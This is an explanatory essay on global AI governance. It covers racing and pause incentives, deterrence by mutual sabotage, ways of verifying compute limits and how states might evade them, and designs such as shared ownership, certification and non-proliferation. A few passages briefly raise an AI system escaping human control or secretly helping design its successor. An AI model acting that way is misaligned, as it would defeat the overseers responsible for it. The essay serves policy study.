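Let p be the chance that a state that cheats on an agreement gains a decisive lead, and let d be the weight it gives to future payoffs relative to present ones. If p is 0.3, d must be at least 0.71 for cooperation to last. Once p reaches one half, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. An institution that discovers a breach within a month lowers p, because the cheat has less time to build such a lead. In a stag hunt, where each state does best by cooperating if the other does too, repetition mainly helps by giving each state a record of how the other has behaved.

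Regimes also link issues, so a state that breaks its word on one loses something on another. In the worked example, when a catastrophe is three times as bad as a sole lead is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.6 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If the rival would respond to racing by withdrawing trade worth more than 0.1, pausing becomes the better reply and the game becomes a stag hunt. When a catastrophe is six times as bad as a sole lead is good, the game is already a stag hunt, and a state must be at least 38% confident that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice. A penalty of 0.1 for racing against a pausing rival lowers that threshold to 29%.

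Linking separate issues in a negotiation creates losers inside governments. Keohane points out that a department will resist giving something up so that another can reach its goals. If Washington offered China chips in return for safety measures, the officials who run export controls would see their policy weakened to serve another department's goals. A regime that covers both issues makes the same negotiators responsible for the whole exchange.

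Finally, a regime makes bargaining easier. Members have a regular place to meet, staff to prepare proposals, and definitions they have already agreed on. In a stag hunt, this helps them choose among several acceptable arrangements, for example when deciding which training runs a pause would cover. In a prisoner's dilemma, they must also agree on penalties, so they have more to negotiate and benefit more from a forum.

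There is some evidence that regimes affect behaviour. When rich countries wanted to keep out foreign goods in the 1970s and 1980s, they often negotiated "voluntary" export limits with the exporting country, partly to avoid openly breaking the trade rules. The rules influenced governments, but governments also looked for ways around them. Keohane's main cases concern trade and money among advanced market economies. Security agreements between rivals are harder, because a partner that cheats on AI might threaten a country's independence, whereas cheating on tariffs only reduces some of its exports.

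### Different goods need different members

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by whose efforts decide the outcome. Some depend on the weakest participant, some on everyone's combined effort, and some on a single best effort, while others require states to refrain from an action. AI presents problems of all these kinds, and each kind needs an institution with different members and different means of holding them to their promises.

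| AI problem | What decides the outcome | Who must take part | What would keep them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a dangerous model | The least careful holder | Every country where someone has one | Help with security, and penalties for those who refuse it |
| Warning of incidents | The country that stays silent | Every country where an incident could begin | Protection for those who report, and penalties for concealment |
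| Safety research | The best single effort | One capable country or a small group | Shared funding if no country will pay alone |
| Reducing AI-assisted fraud and hacking | The sum of efforts | As many countries as possible, above all the largest | Shared funding and cooperation between police forces |
| Pausing frontier development | Mutual restraint | Every state that could build frontier AI | Inspections, trade penalties and shared benefits |

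Smallpox is the classic case of a problem whose solution depends on the weakest participant, because the disease could return from any country that had failed to eliminate it. Poor countries needed help more than threats. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, about $100 million of foreign aid helped to produce benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive, and the campaign almost failed. A country with badly protected AI models may similarly need engineers and money. But aid alone would not always be enough, because the owner of a dangerous model may want to use it, whereas nobody profited from keeping smallpox in circulation.

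Warnings can also fail if a single country withholds information. When SARS broke out, Chinese authorities kept it secret while it spread abroad. The international health rules then in force required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new disease. A rule on AI incidents that listed only familiar kinds would likewise miss new ones. Harsh penalties for having an incident would give governments a reason to hide it, so it makes more sense to punish concealment.

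Safety research can begin with very few participants. If a discovery is worth more to one country than it costs to make, that country has reason to pay for the whole project, and others can use the result if it is published. Research in the United States produced the polio vaccines that other countries then used. If the discovery costs more than it is worth to any one country but less than it is worth to all of them together, they have to pool their money, as European governments did to build the physics laboratory CERN. Suppose a safety method costs 10 and is worth 6 to the United States, 5 to China and 4 to everyone else. No country would pay for it alone, although it is worth 15 to all of them together. Once the method is found, however, it protects people only if the developers of dangerous systems use it, so protection again depends on the least careful developer.

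A pause is the hardest of these problems, because every state that could build frontier AI has a reason to keep going while the others pause. The Montreal Protocol overcame a similar incentive in two ways. Members restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. From 1990, rich members also covered the extra costs that poorer members incurred by complying. These transfers, which economists call side payments, had reached $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote.

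The trade restrictions were credible because members had their own reason to impose them. Without the restrictions, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country would be bound by a treaty with too few members to work. Once most countries had joined, a country lost more by staying out than it gained. In Barrett's terms, the treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the others do.

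States could copy this for AI by refusing to sell chips, chipmaking machines or computing services to countries outside an agreement, and by sharing medicines and safe models with those inside it. But trade penalties do not always work. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted trade with countries that undermined its fishing limits. The restrictions had little influence because the convention had only about 35 members, and a country with a large home market or buyers elsewhere could ignore them. The United States and China both have very large home markets, so a coalition of smaller countries could make racing more expensive for them but would struggle to make them stop.

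The comparison with ozone is also too favourable to AI agreements. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, argues that treaty design only partly explains why the Montreal Protocol worked and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not. The chemicals that harmed the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive and powerful energy companies resisted it. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, because its developers expect large profits and a less capable system is often a poor substitute for a better one.

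Anomaly also criticises Barrett for treating some moral aims, such as human rights, as global public goods. His warning applies to AI too. The United States and China both have reason to fear an AI system escaping human control, even if they disagree about free speech. If negotiators add aims that only one side considers good, they lose the common interest that made agreement possible.

### Can nations do without global rules?

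National regulation has advantages. A legislature can pass a law without persuading a rival nation, courts can enforce it, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. National rules can also spread to other countries on their own. In the 1970s, governments required tankers to have separate tanks for oil and ballast water, to try to stop them from washing out oil at sea. Inspectors could easily check the equipment, and ports could turn away ships that lacked it. As more ports did so, owners had more reason to buy the new design. AI buyers could likewise insist on particular security features, and a developer might prefer to sell one design in every market.

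Domestic law would not reach a rival's army or laboratory. A country can enforce its rules on foreign tankers because they have to enter ports to earn money, but a developer can use its most dangerous model entirely inside its own country. A government may also hesitate to regulate its own companies strictly if it cannot tell whether foreign ones face similar limits. National law is still necessary for any agreement, because a government that promises other countries restraint must be able to impose it at home.

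Another strategy is for a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies secure their AI supply chains, build quickly and limit their adversaries' access to chips. They would use their strength to defend themselves and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them. The coalition could also spend part of its lead on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that some supporters of racing think slowing down would also delay safety research, because that research depends on advanced systems.

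The coalition strategy appeals most to people who think an agreement with China is unattainable. It would also give the coalition something to bargain with later. But a coalition needs its own institutions, because if its members' companies kept racing one another, they could use up the lead that was supposed to give them time for safety work. China would also have to choose between trusting the coalition and trying to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially likely if a leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Chinese leaders would have no reason to trust a promise that the coalition could break without penalty once it had won. To reassure them, the coalition might need to give China a way to check its systems or a share in controlling them, which would mean building a wider institution that includes China.

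A third strategy is deterrence through sabotage. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. If the threat works, governments avoid provocative projects and nobody has to carry it out.

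MAIM doesn't require trust or a treaty, and states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states may end up in MAIM by default. The threat of sabotage could also reduce the value of winning, which makes racing less attractive in most of the formal models.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone knows what counts as a nuclear attack. AI advances by degrees, and no single training run obviously marks a bid for domination. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that states could not monitor red lines even if they drew them, and questions whether sabotage would stop a project at all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*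 adds that MAIM lacks the threat of retaliation central to nuclear deterrence. It depends instead on preventing a bid for dominance, so a state that detected the project too late would have lost its chance to stop it.

Poor detection would also produce false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of secretly racing, and an intelligence service judges correctly 80% of the time whether it is doing so. When the service raises an alarm, the rival is racing only 31% of the time. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a rival that had kept its word, and each mistaken attack on a nuclear power could start a war. If the service were right 99% of the time, about 92% of alarms would be true.

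Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, they object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so threatening to stop it is closer to self-defence. It adds that norms change, and that nuclear deterrence would once have sounded absurd too. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of aggression, but it does not help a government tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance.

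To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities and make these centres more transparent to one another. Rivals would have to agree on much of this, and an institution could supply the information that the threat of sabotage depends on. Fear of sabotage may give states a reason to negotiate, but relying on it to enforce undefined rules is dangerous.

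### Too early, too slow, or a gift to incumbents?

Some critics think global rules would be set before anyone knows which systems are dangerous. A poor standard can last for decades. One economist has argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout survives only because people have already learned it. A treaty that fixed a limit on computing power today might likewise keep a bad measure of danger in use.

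This is a good argument against rigid limits, but a weaker one against starting to build institutions. Governments can exchange warnings and compare tests before they agree on a threshold, and doing so may help them decide where to set it. They can also tighten a treaty later. The Montreal Protocol first required members to halve their use of certain chemicals, and later versions covered almost 100 substances, which countries are phasing out. Keohane argues that regimes usually grow out of earlier ones, so a government that waits until a danger is certain may have nothing to build on.

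Others worry that negotiations would move too slowly. Talks on oil pollution from ships began in the 1920s, and governments did not find an effective approach until the 1970s. AI companies may release several generations of models during a single negotiation. States can shorten the process by letting technical bodies update a treaty's details. Members of the World Health Organization, for example, are bound by new health regulations unless they reject them. Two countries can also agree faster than 190. If highly dangerous systems are only a few years away, a comprehensive treaty would probably arrive too late, and a narrow agreement between the United States and China would have a better chance.

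The complaint that rules protect incumbents is partly right. A large company can afford audits that would bankrupt a small one, and a global pause could preserve the lead of the countries already ahead. Keohane warns that regimes are not automatically good, and that some exist to benefit their members at outsiders' expense. Powerful states can also make it harder for others to refuse their terms, even before negotiations begin. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves, which left Britain less able to resist American plans for the world economy.

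Negotiators can reduce this problem by applying expensive rules only to the most dangerous systems, paying for smaller countries' compliance and giving those countries a vote on later changes. Large companies can gain from the absence of global rules as well as from badly designed ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including limits on its use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

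## Can rivals check that an agreement is being kept?

A state that agrees to slow its AI programme will want to know whether its rival has slowed down too. Checking this, known as verification, is difficult because inspections that reassure one government can expose secrets the other has good reason to keep. Researchers have designed schemes for AI that try to avoid this problem, mostly by monitoring the chips that run it. Much of the equipment these schemes need does not exist yet, and monitoring gets harder every year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

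### What inspectors must see, and what they must not

States rarely limit their weapons by agreement, although rivals could save a lot of money by keeping the same balance of power with smaller arsenals. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

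Monitoring must therefore catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a cheat is

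[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses once its cheating comes to light. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If λ is 10%, monitors need to catch an unfinished programme a third of the time, but if λ is 20%, that rises to about 88%. A technology that lets a cheating state succeed quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is likely to uncover more of the state's other secrets.

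Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, but the superpowers reached it only after they came to see the risks of inspection as mild.

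Coe and Vaynman expect transparency to conflict only mildly with security when the thing to be limited is large, slow to produce, found at few sites and easy to tell from civilian equipment, and when few other secrets are kept nearby. The biggest AI data centres are large and few, and private companies own many of them. But the same chips can train a customer service program or a system for attacking power grids. The machines that inspectors would want to examine also hold secrets, including customers' data and training methods. They hold models' weights too, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, so a spy who copied the weights would have the model.

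Military uses of AI are harder still to verify. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that explosives are just as useful after inspectors count them, but a cyber weapon works only while its target does not know about it, so listing it for inspectors compromises it. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, mainly constrains regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. The missile treaty is a partial exception, since it let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases.

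Inspections would pose different risks to China and the United States. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a government that hides more about its economy and politics has more to lose from any inspection, which should make Beijing more reluctant than Washington. But whichever country has the better models has more for inspectors to steal.

### Why compute is the usual target

Developers need algorithms, data and compute, the processing power of specialised chips, to build an AI model. Compute is the easiest of these to monitor. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a small drive, but chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. A cheat could not easily manage without those chips, because they do AI work so much better than ordinary processors. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on far more people.

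*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, concentrates on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. This includes training frontier models and running them for mass use, but excludes most universities and small firms. The number of chips is still large. The paper cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

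A satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Two rivals could therefore check a cap on the number or size of large sites mostly from outside, as rivals once counted warships. Such a cap would hold back medical research along with dangerous models. Checking any rule about which models a country may train requires that country's help.

### A verification scheme, step by step

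Baker and colleagues build their framework around the four ways to cheat on a rule about large-scale computing. A developer can lie about what its declared chips did, openly do something forbidden and hope nobody notices, use declared chips for undeclared work, or hide some chips. A scheme is only about as good as its weakest defence, because a sensible cheat will choose the easiest route.

Governments first need to know who has the AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, while others monitored the factories to register every new chip. Inspectors at the data centres would not need to check every chip. If an operator had secretly moved 1% of its declared chips elsewhere, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would not detect undeclared chips, such as those already smuggled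 into China.

Chips might also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to identify itself, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

**Site detection.** Satellite and infrared images, electricity records and the order books of cooling equipment suppliers could help reveal a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues treat these as supplements, because a determined state could build underground or underwater. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching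 for buildings, because developers are getting better at linking many small sites into one large system, while the supply chain for chips is narrow.

Each operator would then declare what its chips had been doing, including the models, data and code involved, so that inspectors could account for nearly all the available chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are equivalent to about 400 chips working secretly all month, and the importance of that gap depends on what 400 chips can do.

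Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. An inspector could pick one of these copies at random, resume training from it on trusted chips with the declared code and data, and see whether the result is close to the next saved copy. A developer might forge copies that pass this test without doing the declared training, so inspectors would need further tests.

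Re-computation shows that declared work happened but does not rule out undeclared work. Power meters could help detect undeclared work. If a cluster drew more electricity than its declared work required, or took suspiciously long to finish, it might have been doing something else too. Inspectors could also attach network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

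Inspectors might not need to see the details of what chips are computing if they could make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the far larger volume of data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together.

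The most precise evidence would come from the AI chips. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, could make each chip keep signed records of its work. Chips could also block forbidden programs. But such features have a poor record against attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's comparable technologies in 2024. Engineers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

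**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Building a frontier model takes a lot of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could interview employees about narrow, agreed questions, and offer rewards and anonymity to those who reported a violation. If 200 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government that planned to cheat would keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. As AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, the government will need fewer people.

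Governments can use spies and intercepted messages to check on a rival without its cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, and countries without strong intelligence services have to take the accusation on trust. The United States and China would at least have strong reasons to monitor each other closely.

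Inspectors will sometimes find an anomaly with an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to anomalies in stages, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary halt to the suspect cluster. Partial penalties would follow only after these steps.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

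Several of these steps require a developer to hand over its most valuable secrets. Some proposed designs would confirm that the developer had obeyed a rule without revealing anything else. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one that combines cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre.

A commitment is a kind of digital fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the file it comes from, but any change to the file would change the fingerprint. As a developer trains a model, special hardware in its data centre makes fingerprints of the data, code and results. The inspecting state receives only these fingerprints. Later the developer brings the real files to a data centre that both sides guard, where computers check that the files match the fingerprints, run the inspectors' tests and release the verdict. The tests can stay secret too. This matters because a test of whether a model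 knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass them.

Very little information can leak through the verdicts themselves. A thousand "pass" or "fail" verdicts contain at most a thousand bits, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion. The danger is that someone will get information out of the building another way, for example by hiding a transmitter in the equipment or bribing a guard.

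The non-profit OpenMined has tried part of this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without showing each other the data. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while a program runs. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method at scale today.

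However, the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, while a treaty would have to work against a government that wanted to cheat. Harack warns that chipmakers did not design confidential computing to withstand great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to bet on it holding if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Chinese inspectors would also be unlikely to trust a verification chip designed by an American company, and vice versa. The two sides could agree on a simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices to look for additions, but nobody has shown that this would catch a well-hidden flaw.

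Even flawless hardware would leave two gaps. First, a fingerprint proves that a file is the one the hardware recorded, but not that the hardware recorded everything, so a country could defeat the scheme by using a second set of chips elsewhere. Second, a verdict on a model is only as reliable as the test behind it, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is too immature to establish many of the properties governments would care about.

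### How soon could it work?

The most optimistic of the main studies is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They pessimistically assume that developers can spread training over many sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties have to cover that work too. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

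| Study | What states could use now | What needs more work | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most technical methods | Years for most, but under two to design and test one device that fits onto existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews, whistleblower programmes, intelligence | Network taps, power sensors, secure chips | No date; possibly millions of sensors, or $120 billion to replace 4 million chips |
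| Harack and colleagues | Checks on jointly run projects | Rules on data-centre computing | Five years of serious effort |

The three reports agree that people can start checking before the equipment is ready, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the reports are not independent. Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage on both the Oxford and RAND ones. The estimates are also informed judgments about equipment nobody has tested against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they say cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

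"Serious effort" would also require far more money than the field had in 2025. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. Interest has grown since then. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI.

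Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager were more doubtful in 2024. They thought some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI might have no technical solution, and they found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Trager, who also worked on the Oxford report, has since endorsed a more hopeful view of the engineering. Better engineering does not answer the historical objection, though it might remove one of the reasons great powers have refused inspections.

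### A threshold that catches less each year

Many proposed rules apply to models whose training takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for its reporting rules at 10^26. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

If efficiency triples every year, developers need a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability, and 1/27 as many after three years. A model that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take about 3.7 × 10^24, well under the threshold. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so training the model in three months would take about 32,000 such chips at the start and about 1,200 three years later.

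How fast efficiency improves is uncertain. In "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate of improvement had reached about fourfold a year. The table shows how these rates would affect a threshold of 10^26.

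| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| Worked example | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |

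Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities closely, and their data end in 2023. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the number of chips needed falls by five-sixths in three years, and newer chips would reduce it further.

Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At a tripling rate they would have to cut it by two-thirds annually, and inspectors would soon be visiting universities and ordinary businesses. Small errors would also start to matter, so a method that is accurate enough when an agreement begins may be useless a few years later. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster. In three months the other 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is a sixth of what the dangerous model requires at the start, but four times what it requires after three years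 of tripling.

The delay before verification is ready matters for the same reason. If efficiency tripled every year during the five years that Harack and colleagues think necessary, the 32,000-chip training run would need only about 130 chips by the end. Inspectors would then have new tools for overseeing frontier AI, but little hope of stopping a state from building what had been at the frontier five years earlier.

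Distributed training makes small sites more important to monitor. If developers can train one model across many places, a state could divide a forbidden run among clusters that are each too small to attract inspection. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that might look harmless alone but not in combination with others, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Tracking chips from the factory would still work if small buyers were not exempt. Whistleblowers could also help, since running many sites usually takes more people than running one.

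### Compute after training, and models already released

A limit on a model's initial training can also miss the compute that developers now use to improve its answers afterward. Some of this compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and some goes to letting finished models work longer on a question. Scher and Thiergart concede that agreements may have to cover these stages too. Reinforcement learning is especially hard for inspectors to identify because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Slow connections that allow a chatbot to serve customers may therefore allow part of this training as well.

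A company's internal use of a model is harder to see than the products it sells. Testing public products would not reveal an unreleased system that was writing malicious code or helping to design its successor. A rival that could hide such a system would have more to gain from cheating.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, counting chips does not control who has the model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and a user can often remove the safeguards with a little further training. An agreement would therefore have to require tests before publication and protection against theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of dangerous models inside a few heavily protected data centres and monitoring those centres closely. This would be possible only for models that nobody had already released or stolen.

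Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can permanently prevent access to a given capability. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. If preparing took too long, governments could gain time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, though at a high cost. The extra time would be most useful against hacking, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have one like it. It would be less useful against an engineered pathogen, since vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software repairs. It would help against a system that people could not control only if researchers used the time to learn how to control it.

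## What forms could global governance of AI take?

Governments could agree on safety standards and let companies build AI, or they could allow only one international body to build the most powerful systems. Most proposals fall somewhere between these extremes. More centralised designs could generally control more of the danger, but they require states to give up more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the options by who enforces the rules and by whether they apply to a technology's development, its spread to new owners, or its use. They think only a few designs could restrain armies as well as companies. Under non-proliferation, a small club of states keeps the technology and stops others from getting it. Under verifiable limits, every state accepts a ceiling on what it builds and lets others check. Under an international monopoly, one jointly governed body holds the technology. A single state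 might also get far enough ahead to make the rules alone, without needing other states' agreement.

### Shared ownership of companies

The design closest to present arrangements needs no new international body. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which companies build AGI, people and governments around the world own shares in them, and the country where a company is based regulates it. His main example is a single American corporation. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares up to perhaps 20% per country. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

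Bostrom's main argument is that property law has been tested over a long time, unlike an institution invented for AGI. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares in the AGI company, so they would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. A rival government with a stake in the profits would also have a little less reason to race, though Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own programme.

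Bostrom also thinks the model would be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that they alone owned, in equal shares, would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. Both numbers are close to complete inequality, and neither measures control very well. In one of his illustrations, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes. If a company had 900 shares with one vote, 99 with ten and one with a thousand, the owner of that last share would have 35% of the votes and 0.1% of the profits.

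Bostrom's corporate model depends heavily on the host government's restraint. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its AI models, but the order did not affect anyone's shares. A foreign investor in Bostrom's corporation could similarly keep receiving dividends but lose access to the technology. Bostrom acknowledges that the host might restrict sales on security grounds.

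Shareholders could vote for more caution, but the model by itself does not limit what other companies or armies build. In the version with several companies, they would keep competing. In the version with one company, governments would help it pull ahead, for example by denying chips to its competitors, and development would become much more concentrated than it is now.

### Common standards and certified countries

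Governments could agree on minimum rules for civilian AI. In "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. Inspectors would check whether a government had adopted the agreed standards and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

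Global governance of AI could work like that of civil aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments set safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Its council, which now has 36 member states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object. A government that cannot meet a standard may tell the others how its own rules differ. ICAO audits national regulators but cannot ground an aircraft.

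The pressure to comply with ICAO standards comes mostly from countries that airlines want to fly to. In May 2021 American officials found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of those standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law without a court order and regained its rating in September 2023.

States settled for standards in aviation after rejecting proposals for international control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) discusses the historian Waqar Zaidi's work on "technological internationalism", a movement that hoped to bring peace by putting aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. At the 1932 disarmament conference, France proposed placing heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations and internationalising civil aircraft, but other governments would not agree. Australia and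 New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes in 1944, but their plan also failed.

Certification suits problems in which everyone gains from sharing the same rules. A developer would rather pass one set of safety tests than a different set in each country, and a hospital could buy a foreign model with more confidence. Small countries could also take part without building AI themselves, though they would need a real say in setting the standards. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven rich countries had joined all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

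The proposal's weakness is that it leaves out military AI. Trade penalties would not restrain an army, because an army does not need to sell anything abroad. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include Trager, support certification for civilian systems but conclude that certification would not stop a military race. Countries with large home markets could also ignore the penalties.

### A club that keeps others out

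Non-proliferation accepts that a few states will have the technology and tries to stop others from getting it. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get help with nuclear energy, and the five powers promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

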